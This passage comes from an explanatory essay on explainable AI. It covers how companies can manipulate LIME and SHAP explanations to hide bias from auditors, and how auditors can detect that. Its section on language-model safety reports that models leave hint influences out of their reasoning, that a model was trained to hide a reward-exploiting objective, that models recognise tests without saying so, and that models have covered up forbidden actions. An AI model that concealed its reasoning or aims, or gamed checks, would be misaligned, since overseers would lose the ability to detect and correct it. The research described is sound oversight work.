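| Crime in US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The versions built to mislead LIME made the same decision as the original model in every test case. Those built to mislead SHAP matched the original for 91% of the COMPAS defendants and for 75–80% of cases in the other datasets, so hiding the bias from SHAP meant changing some of the original model's decisions.

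The weakness is that both methods test a model on altered records, many of which describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of adult convictions. The explanation depends heavily on the model's predictions for these artificial records, but its predictions for real defendants determine who goes to jail. A model that treats the two kinds of record differently can therefore discriminate in practice and still look harmless when examined.

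SHAP was somewhat harder to mislead. When Slack and colleagues used two meaningless features to draw credit away from race, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of the COMPAS defendants. They attributed this to local accuracy, the requirement that SHAP values add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread the values across several features when no single one stands out. They also found that models built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, so an auditor gains some protection by not announcing which method they will use. These results mean that a harmless-looking explanation is weak evidence about a model whose owner might cheat, though they are not evidence that COMPAS itself hides anything.

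A company can also mislead people through the explanation without changing its model. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of this research, the company can build a second model that closely imitates the unfair one but appears fair, and present it as the explanation. The review cites a proof that this remains possible even when the real model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations and does not inspect the model. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes a study of bail decisions in which people trusted a model less when its explanation mentioned race or gender, and more when it mentioned features relevant to the task. Because features are correlated, both explanations could match the model's decisions closely.

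### How well the defences work

Most defences make the artificial records more realistic. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of SHAP that draws replacement values from people similar to the case, and a version of LIME that follows rules about which combinations of values are possible. Both resisted the manipulation better than the standard methods. A large difference between the standard and rule-bound LIME explanations can also expose a manipulated model. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a newer defence for LIME and SHAP.

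Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, check whether a model treats artificial records differently from real ones. The auditor collects records of real people, runs the model on them, and measures how well each decision matches the decisions for the most similar people. The auditor then repeats this for the artificial records that LIME or SHAP creates. If these fit much worse, the model may be treating them differently. When Carmichael and Scheirer discarded the records that fit badly and recomputed the explanation on the COMPAS data, race appeared in it again.

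They tried this on three honest models and five manipulated ones, using the same datasets as Slack and colleagues. For SHAP, any threshold on the detection score between 0.00 and 0.12 separated the honest models from the manipulated ones. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. A threshold of 0.10 would have flagged the honest COMPAS model as manipulated, and 0.13 would have missed two manipulated models. Carmichael and Scheirer could find these ranges because they knew which models were manipulated, but a real auditor would have to choose a threshold without knowing that.

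All five manipulated models also used the original technique, so the test provides little evidence about whether the defence would work against a company that knows of it and adapts. Baniecki and Biecek also found that few defences published by 2023 clearly dealt with hidden triggers that change an explanation, tampering with the data used to compute it, or attacks on concept-based methods such as TCAV.

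### Choices that favour the company

A company can steer its explanations without any such trick, because it must make choices with no objectively right answer. Bordt and colleagues identify four: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model, and the reference data the method compares each person with. Their experiments used small public datasets.

| What the company chooses | What Bordt and colleagues found |
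|---|---|
| Method | Four methods gave markedly different attributions for the same person and model |
| Which counterfactual to report | Each person in the German credit data had more than 100 |
| Model | Two models agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP values could differ even where they agreed |
| Reference data | Comparing someone with their own group, not with everybody, moved almost all the attribution from one feature to another |

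The choice of reference data matters most for discrimination. If a lender compares a woman only with other women, SHAP must give her sex an attribution of zero, because replacing "female" with "female" does not change the model's output. The lender could defend this choice by saying that it compares similar people.

The company could also exploit chance in training. Caraker and colleagues apply their theorem to a feature that stands in for race, such as a postcode, and another feature that is strongly correlated with it and about equally important. Whether SHAP ranks the postcode higher is then close to a coin flip between training runs. If the runs were independent, a company that trained five models would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one for which SHAP ranks the postcode lower, and could submit that one. Günther and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which researchers developed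 models together with their explanations so that the explanations always looked harmless.

A regulator could reduce this freedom by prescribing the method, settings and reference group. But the company would still choose the model, and would know exactly which method would be used to explain it. Bordt and colleagues argue that even full access to the code would not let an auditor identify the correct explanation, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. That seems right for questions such as how much race contributed to a score, but it is less convincing for narrower questions that have a definite answer, such as whether a defendant's rating changes when only their recorded race changes.

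Bordt and colleagues concluded that anyone unwilling to give companies this discretion should forbid black boxes and require inherently interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expected such models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested them in an adversarial setting.

### How many explanations an auditor would need

An auditor with no access to the model could collect decisions and explanations from many people and check whether the two are consistent. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases this takes. They treat an explanation as a claim that the model follows a simple rule for everyone in some region around the person who received it. The auditor tests the claim by finding other people in that region and counting how many received decisions that break the rule.

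Let *λ* be the share of the population in the smallest region, and *ε* the error that the auditor will tolerate in estimating how many explanations are bad. When *ε* is small, the number of cases *n* must be at least roughly

$$n\gtrsim\frac{c}{\epsilon\,\lambda}$$

where *c* is a constant. With fewer cases, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that the audit can succeed once the number of cases is large enough in proportion to 1/*λ*, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

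A region that covers one defendant in 1,000 would contain only about six people in the ProPublica data. Regions can shrink quickly as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the population lies on three nested spheres and the model decides differently for people on the middle one. A linear explanation for someone on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where *d* is the number of features. That limit is one person in 729 with seven features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

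Checking explanations may be easier on real data than in this example. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that auditors can check anchors on tables with few features, where each rule may cover many people. Their result does not apply to SHAP, because a SHAP value implies nothing definite about a region. They stress that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for trust, since an explanation can match nearby decisions and still mislead in another way. They believe that pressure groups that pool their members' explanations can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model than these individual cases provide.

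### Why a zero attribution for race proves little

Even an honest explanation can miss discrimination, because a model may rely on a proxy, a feature closely associated with race or sex. Suppose a risk score rates defendants as high risk if they live in a certain district and low risk otherwise. More Black defendants than white defendants live there, but Black and white defendants from the same area are rearrested at the same rate.

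| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High risk (live in the district) | 800 | 200 |
| High risk and arrested again | 400 | 100 |
| Low risk (live elsewhere) | 200 | 800 |
| Low risk and arrested again | 50 | 200 |
| Not arrested again | 550 | 700 |
| Not arrested again, but high risk | 400 (73%) | 100 (14%) |

The model never uses race. With high-risk ratings counted as 1 and low-risk ratings as 0, the average rating is 0.5, and the usual form of SHAP gives a district resident +0.5 for the district and exactly zero for race. Changing only a defendant's race would not change their rating either. An anchor that labels everyone in the district high risk would pass any consistency check. Yet among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were five times as likely to have a high-risk rating.

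Another form of SHAP lets the unknown features vary as they do among people who share the known ones. Learning that a defendant is Black then raises the expected rating from 0.5 to 0.8, because 80% of Black defendants live in the district. For a Black resident of the district, this version gives race +0.15 and the district +0.35. Neither version is wrong. The usual one shows which inputs the model responds to, and the other also credits race for the information it carries about the district. A company would presumably publish the usual version and its critics the other, which is the kind of dispute Bordt and colleagues predict.

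European Union law prohibits direct discrimination, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. A zero attribution for race is relevant to direct discrimination, but whether a rule indirectly discriminates depends on its effects and justification. An employer that screened applicants with the district rule could have indirectly discriminated even though its software had no record of anyone's race.

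Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examine whether insights from post-hoc explanations can meet the definitions in European non-discrimination law. They conclude that the methods are useful in many cases but cannot guarantee their insights, so nobody should rely on them alone to ensure fair outcomes in high-stakes decisions. They also find the law inadequate for algorithmic decisions. Legal tests differ between countries and sectors, so the same pattern of outcomes may have different legal consequences for a European employer and a US lender.

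### Comparing outcomes by group

An auditor needs to be able to run the model to check whether explanations relate to it at all. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with that access should ignore the company's explanations and test the model's decisions directly, on data the auditor chooses. LIME's explanations made the race-only model look fair for every test defendant, but counting its ratings by race would have shown that it rated all the Black defendants high risk and none of the others.

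The manipulation would have done little to hide discrimination from such a count. A model can give harmless answers about impossible people and still discriminate against real people, but not if its answers about real people are harmless too. The company could still give the auditor a different model from the one it uses, so auditors should compare the model's answers with records of past decisions, preferably obtained from the courts.

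An outcome audit also needs far fewer cases than a check of explanations may require. If the false positive rate is 30% in one group and 20% in another, an auditor with data on about 300 people from each group who were not arrested again would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, however many features the model has. Small groups, such as older women from one ethnic minority, are harder to study because the auditor may not find 300 such people.

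Auditors still have to decide which rates to compare. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true, as in the district example, where half of the people rated high risk in each group were arrested again, but the false positive rates were 73% and 14%. Caraker and colleagues cite proofs from 2017 that such measures of fairness cannot all hold when the groups' underlying rates differ. The false positive rate seems more relevant to the risk of needless jail, but choosing it is a moral and legal judgment that auditors cannot settle by explaining the model.

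The data can mislead as well. Rearrest is an imperfect measure of reoffending, because a heavily policed district will produce more arrests for the same amount of crime. Courts can't observe whether people they kept in jail would have been arrested if released. An auditor also needs to know each person's race or sex, which the organisation may not have recorded.

Companies can manipulate outcome audits too. Baniecki and Biecek describe a way of selecting a sample of cases that makes a model look fair while closely resembling the full data, so auditors should draw the sample themselves. When several auditors share the work, dishonest ones can also distort the result. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated 39 auditors who pooled their results on a language model while up to 19 of them tried to make it look fair. Without a defence, the dishonest auditors succeeded in 97% of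 audits. Taking the median of the auditors' results reduced this to 24%, and the defence proposed in the paper reduced it to 3%. These success rates can be measured because the auditors are estimating a quantity with a true value, which an attribution for race often lacks.

An auditor with the source code and training data could go further, for example by retraining the model without the district and measuring how the error rates change. Bordt and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of staff and money, and may be impractical for a system built by a large team. Even full disclosure leaves room for manipulation, because an auditor may struggle to prove that a reasonable-looking choice of data or settings was improper.

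### Explanations as leads

Error rates can show that one group fares worse without showing why, and explanations can suggest possible causes. In the district example, an auditor who had found the gap could run SHAP, see that the district accounts for every high-risk rating, and ask what the company could use instead. If the number of missed court dates predicted rearrest as well with a smaller gap, the company would find it harder to argue that using the district was necessary. The auditor should choose the method and reference data. The auditor should also check the result by changing or removing the feature, since an attribution alone could point to the wrong one of two correlated features.

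The company's own explanations may sometimes be useful leads too. If they name race as a main reason, the auditor has good grounds to investigate, because a company with something to hide would have preferred a different explanation. The auditor learns very little from explanations that don't mention race. Explanations are more trustworthy when a company's own staff use them to look for discrimination before release, provided the company wants them to find it. Bordt and colleagues also consider post-hoc explanations useful in this cooperative setting.

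## Explaining language models in safety checks

A general-purpose language model has no single task on which auditors could measure its errors. The same model may help with homework, write software and carry out long jobs for a company with little supervision. Developers who check such a model before release worry mainly that it might give dangerous assistance, such as help with making a weapon, or that it might have a hidden aim, which it pursues against their intentions while appearing to behave well.

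Testers can check whether a model gives dangerous assistance by asking for it and reading the answers, so explanations matter less for that check. A hidden aim is harder to test for, because a harmless answer can come from a sound model or from one that behaves well only when tested. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes a passage in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines misalignment as a property of a model's computation that "need not be observable". Checking for misalignment in this sense requires finding out why the model gave its output, so a merely plausible explanation doesn't help.

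Developers have three kinds of evidence about this: the reasons a model gives after answering, the reasoning it writes before answering, and researchers' analysis of its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text).

### What models leave out of their reasons

Radiologists could check GPT-4's reasons against the scan, but a developer who asks a model why it gave an answer has nothing similar to check the model's reply against.

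Reasoning that the model writes before answering is more promising because it can affect the answer. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. But the model may not use all of this reasoning, and other factors that it doesn't write down may affect its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a study in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

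Researchers often use a hint test to measure what the reasoning leaves out. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint added, and keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint might be a remark that an expert favours C, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Since the hint changed the answer, a faithful account should mention it. The score is

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hint}}$$

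Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these influenced models' answers without being mentioned in the written reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. According to Young, when a hint influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation may still be incomplete. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

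Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those that included one. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size.

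Small differences between these rates mean little, because it is hard to judge whether a passage acknowledges a hint. Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some of the methods agreed barely more often than by chance.

The reasons in a model's final answer seem to be much weaker evidence about the model than the reasoning before it. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them did, though the search may have counted passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and justify a conclusion instead of recounting how the model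 reached it.

Planted hints may not represent ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) instead examines contradictions, such as a model giving the same yes-or-no answer to two logically opposed questions and supporting each with a different line of reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so. In logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is more encouraging because safety checks are mostly concerned with harmful influences, but the result covers only one model on one kind of puzzle.

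A tester can find a recurring fault even if the model rarely acknowledges it. If a model mentions an unwanted influence in 25% of affected cases, independently each time, a tester who reads ten of them has a 94% chance of seeing at least one mention. At 2%, the chance is 18%, and the tester would need to read 149 cases to raise it to 95%. Mentions are unlikely to be independent, however, because training that discourages a model from mentioning something in one case will tend to do so in others. A mention is therefore a useful warning, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the influence is absent. This evidence is even weaker for recent models, which do more of their reasoning without writing it down, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

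### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's own words by studying its activations. At each word, a layer of the network produces a vector *h* of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a single one of these numbers rarely corresponds to a recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that flagged shortcuts in a chest X-ray model, converts *h* into a much longer list of features *z* and then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

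$$z=\text{ReLU}(W_1h+b_1),\qquad \hat{h}=W_2z+b_2$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s so that $\hat{h}$ is close to *h* while only a few features are active at a time. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. After training, they (or a language model they use) read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "question mark" or "danger".

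An explanation made this way can be wrong because the name doesn't fit the feature or because the model doesn't use the feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) studied the second problem with artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although the rebuilt activations captured about 71% of the variation in the originals. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result shows that an autoencoder can rebuild activations accurately without finding the right features.

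An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one output. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation built from sparse features. They run a prompt through this replacement and calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers later features and the next word. They then remove the weak links, group features with similar meanings, and read the remaining paths. Because the replacement only approximates the model, they also suppress or strengthen some features in the original network and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

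*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote poetry, it selected possible rhyming words before it began a line, and when given a patient's symptoms, it internally identified possible diagnoses. Each graph explains the response to a single prompt, so it can show how a suspicious answer arose but gives little assurance about untested prompts.

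### Google DeepMind's test of harmful-intent detectors

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical safety task, detecting requests with harmful intent. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples, so a probe needs no named features and its output doesn't include a reason.

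Smith and colleagues trained the detectors on the activations of Gemma 2, a model with nine billion parameters, using 4,046 requests. They then tested them on 3,850 requests from different sources. Some of the new requests disguised a harmful purpose in ways absent from the training data. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as repeating it in capital letters. Smith and colleagues expected a detector limited to a few meaningful features to perform better on the new requests, because it would be less likely to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

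| Detector | Requests like those in training | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Much worse than the probe | Usually much worse than the probe |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |

Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Even a probe that used the whole reconstructed activation did worse on the new requests than one that used the original activation, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

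The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked well because only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which also improved the probes, since they might otherwise have learned the same shortcut. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could identify such spurious correlations about as well.

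When the results were discussed, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks objected that they do not measure how well an autoencoder decomposes a model. Even a perfect decomposition might not make a detector based on a few features more reliable on new data. This is a fair point about premise 1, but a developer choosing a detector is concerned with premise 5, and the cheaper method without explanations was better on this task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. This fits the DeepMind results, where the team already knew it wanted to detect harmful intent but had not thought of question marks.

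### Anthropic's hidden-objective audit

Anthropic's 2025 audit more closely resembled the search for a hidden aim. Researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers during training, and to conceal this objective. They asked four teams, who knew neither the objective nor how the model had been trained, to look for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data.

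This is good evidence that an audit can find a hidden objective, but weaker evidence that auditors need to explain the model's internals to do so. Marks, who helped lead the audit, later noted that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, also worked well on the training data. Marks concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability methods than the researchers had realised. Also, only four teams took part, so their three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

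In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to this model with a newer method. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone, rewarding descriptions that led to more accurate reconstructions. AI agents with access to these descriptions found the root cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents using other methods, and could succeed without the model's training data. That would be useful to outside auditors, who may not be allowed to see the data. However, both investigations concerned a planted objective, and one that emerged by accident might be less distinct and harder to recognise in a description.

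### How laboratories used explanations in 2026

Anthropic used these prose descriptions when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. One such prompt concerned suicide, where an answer the user can't read could do serious harm. The descriptions repeatedly indicated that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. The descriptions had supported a specific suspicion that the researchers could check, and checking it revealed a fault that a developer could correct.

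The descriptions also contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, they may name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They used other methods, such as changing the prompt and inspecting the training data, to corroborate what the descriptions suggested.

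Another use was to detect when a model's activations represent a prompt as a test but its output does not mention this. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that the descriptions indicated such awareness more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. The rate on ordinary traffic, used as a measure of noise, was 4%, so rates just above 5% would be weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that the rate fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

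Sparse autoencoders remain in use too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) is the safety report for a more capable model. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the company trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and found features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". It then used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. This step matters because a manipulation feature could also be active when a model is only processing text about a manipulative character.

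The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have become more modest about explaining whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that does not show in a model's text and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to know why. Explanations seem well suited to such investigations because the investigators already know that a problem exists and which transcripts to examine.

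Explanations are only one kind of evidence in release decisions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) also covers experience with earlier models, monitoring of training, and the model's ability to reason opaquely and keep secrets. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, where the models' actions were the warning sign. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the next model.

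### What a clean result is worth

A developer who finds a hidden aim in a model has enough reason to delay its release and investigate. Releasing a model requires evidence that it has no serious problems, or that any remaining problem could not cause severe harm. An explanation method can be good at finding problems and still be poor at providing this evidence.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that the audit would wrongly flag 10% of models without one. The table shows how the developer's estimate of a hidden aim should change after the audit.

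| Share of hidden aims that the audit detects | Chance of a hidden aim after an alarm | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22% | 8.5% |
| 75% | 45% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 51% | 0.6% |

An alarm from even the weakest of these audits more than doubles the original 10% estimate, and the developer can then run other tests. But a clean result from that audit barely lowers the estimate. To justify releasing the model based on a clean result, the developer therefore needs a good estimate of how many hidden aims the audit would miss, and nobody has one for aims that arise by accident. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood".

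Clean results from behavioural tests have a similar weakness, which analysis of activations can sometimes expose. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's strategy, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown misaligned behaviour in 0% of test cases. When researchers subtracted the internal signal associated with being tested, the rate rose to 8%. Changing a model's activations can also disrupt its behaviour in other ways, so 8% may not be the true rate outside tests, but the experiment gave good reason to doubt the 0% result.

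Developers could measure how much an audit misses by planting different hidden aims in many copies of a model, mixing them with copies that have none, and asking auditors who don't know which is which to examine them all. If the developer planted 59 aims and the auditors found them all, the developer could be 95% confident that the audit detects at least 95% of aims of that kind. Anthropic's audit tested only one planted aim. Such a test would also have a serious limitation, because researchers can plant only the aims they have thought of, and the result might not apply to other kinds.

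## Costs of explanation and the alternatives to it

An explanation can prevent some harm and still be a poor choice. Premise 5 requires that the gain exceed the costs and that no alternative would have prevented more harm for the same money. The main alternatives are an inherently interpretable model and a black box that people trust because tests have shown it works. The case for the interpretable model depends heavily on how much less accurate it is than a black box.

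### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, incomes and past convictions. On such data, Rudin finds, complex and simple models often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

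Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. The three-rule arrest model uses only age, sex and prior offences, yet the two have similar true and false positive rates on data from Broward County. This is a good argument against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence that interpretable models can match machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin adds that standard machine learning methods also seem to predict reoffending no better than interpretable models do.

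A complicated model can also introduce errors. If clerks independently mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Most of these mistakes will hardly affect the score, but a defendant would struggle to find one that does. Judges may also misunderstand what a secret score covers. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this.

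### The pneumonia model that learned asthma was protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a rule-based system trained on similar data had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

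Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than those without it, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they didn't know what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have done well because they received more aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower accuracy.

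Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible kind of interpretable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. It has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

where *y* records whether the patient died and *g* is a fixed function that converts a probability into a score. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature, which a doctor can look at on a graph, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it practically tied with boosted trees (both 0.783 to 0.784).

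This model learned the asthma pattern too, but a doctor could see it on a graph and delete or redraw it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause.

A post-hoc explanation might also have revealed the asthma problem, because a SHAP plot for the random forest would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk. The interpretable model has a clearer advantage in fixing the problem, because a doctor can change one term without changing the others. If a developer removes asthma from a black box's inputs and retrains it, the new model may learn the same pattern from a related feature, such as wheezing.

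### Why many models can be about equally accurate

In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) try to explain why simple models so often do well. They define the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose performance is close to the best. Their main example is credit data that FICO released for a competition to explain black boxes. Rudin and colleagues say the organisers did not think a model could be both interpretable and accurate on these data.

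| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive risk model (interpretable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The margins of error are about two percentage points, so the table doesn't show that the interpretable model is best, but it gives no reason to prefer a black box. A decision tree with only seven end points also reached about 72%, and software found it in 8.1 seconds.

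Whether a borrower repays depends partly on later events that no application records, such as illness or job loss. When data contain this kind of noise, a complex model tends to fit accidents of the training data, so it does worse on new cases. A developer who notices this will restrict the search to simpler models, many of which will perform about equally well.

A geometric argument also links the size of the Rashomon set to the presence of simple models. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model within a distance *δ* of it, as a deep decision tree often has a shallower tree that behaves almost identically. Any ball of radius *δ* that fits inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model. If ten such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least ten simple models. A larger set has room for more balls, so it is more likely to include a model that people can follow.

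The same research shows a limit of interpretable models. The models in the Rashomon set relied on different features. When Rudin and colleagues scrambled an external estimate of each applicant's risk, the boosted trees' error measure rose by 18%, but the additive model's rose by only 1%. An applicant could therefore get different reasons from two equally accurate models, even if both were interpretable. An interpretable model shows the actual reasons for its decision, but the lender could still have chosen another model that would have approved the loan.

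### Where simple models fall behind

Simple models can be less accurate than complex ones on tabular data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on seven tabular datasets using macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives each class equal weight. XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, beat the better of logistic regression and a decision tree by 0.015 to 0.042 on five datasets, and by 0.098 and 0.190 on the other two. The paper's own neural network, which it counts as fully interpretable, nearly matched XGBoost on the dataset with the 0.190 gap (0.634 against 0.638) but trailed it on the one with the 0.098 gap (0.878 against 0.942). The difference in accuracy therefore depends on which interpretable model a developer tries, as well as on the data.

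One likely cause is interactions among many features. An additive model that includes only the effects of single features and pairs cannot represent an effect that appears only when five features take particular values together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data dominated by such interactions, though they remain competitive on tables in general, particularly small ones.

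An additive model can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps for pairs of features often have such irregular contours that nobody can check them against what they know about the subject. Koike replaces each map with a simple hill-shaped function. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard additive models without feature pairs and nearly as accurate as those with them. A developer who calls a model interpretable should therefore show that its intended readers can understand it.

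Rudin's argument is much harder to apply to images and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a short table of points for pixels would be useless, and Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. The argument from noise is also weaker, because the right label for a clear photograph of a dog is far less uncertain than whether a loan applicant will repay. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) acknowledges that there may be fewer good models to choose from when the data contain little noise. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having them compare parts of a new image with past cases. But this gives people a more limited understanding than three rules do, and large language models have no known equivalent of those rules.

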